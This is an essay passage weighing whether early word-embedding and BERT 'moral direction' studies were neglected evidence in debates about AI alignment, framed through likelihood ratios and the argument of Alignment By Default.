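One view of this history is that people who worried about advanced AI neglected relevant evidence that was easy to obtain. In 2020 *Alignment By Default* called finding human values inside a trained model the main limiting factor. It described a scenario in which researchers locate a few neurons that correspond to those values and the alignment problem is then "basically solved", though it said things were unlikely to be so simple. Researchers on word vectors had been doing a modest version of this search since 2016, with ten word pairs and PCA. Schramowski and colleagues connected their own work to alignment, writing that the goal of putting human values into AI systems might not be insurmountable in the long run.

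The opposing view is that the results addressed a question few people disputed. Yudkowsky and Bostrom both expected a superintelligence to understand what people want. *Alignment By Default* also held that the hard part is "pointing to the thing", not learning it. If both sides of a dispute expect a result equally, its likelihood ratio is 1, and even a remarkable-looking result should not change anyone's view of the dispute.

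Each view is right about a different dispute. The embedding results did almost nothing to settle whether a superintelligence would know what people value, because nearly everyone already thought it would. They did equally little to show whether it would care. But people did disagree, at least implicitly, about whether weak, correctable systems would have a usable grasp of moral concepts long before powerful ones arrived. On that question, the likelihood ratio was above 1, and the evidence was underused.

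*Alignment By Default* warns that researchers might fail to recognise a model's representation of values "even if it were right under our noses", because nobody knows what kind of thing to look for. BERT's moral direction, for example, agreed well with the answers of 263 people, but it remained unclear whether it represented morality or a general liking for pleasant things.
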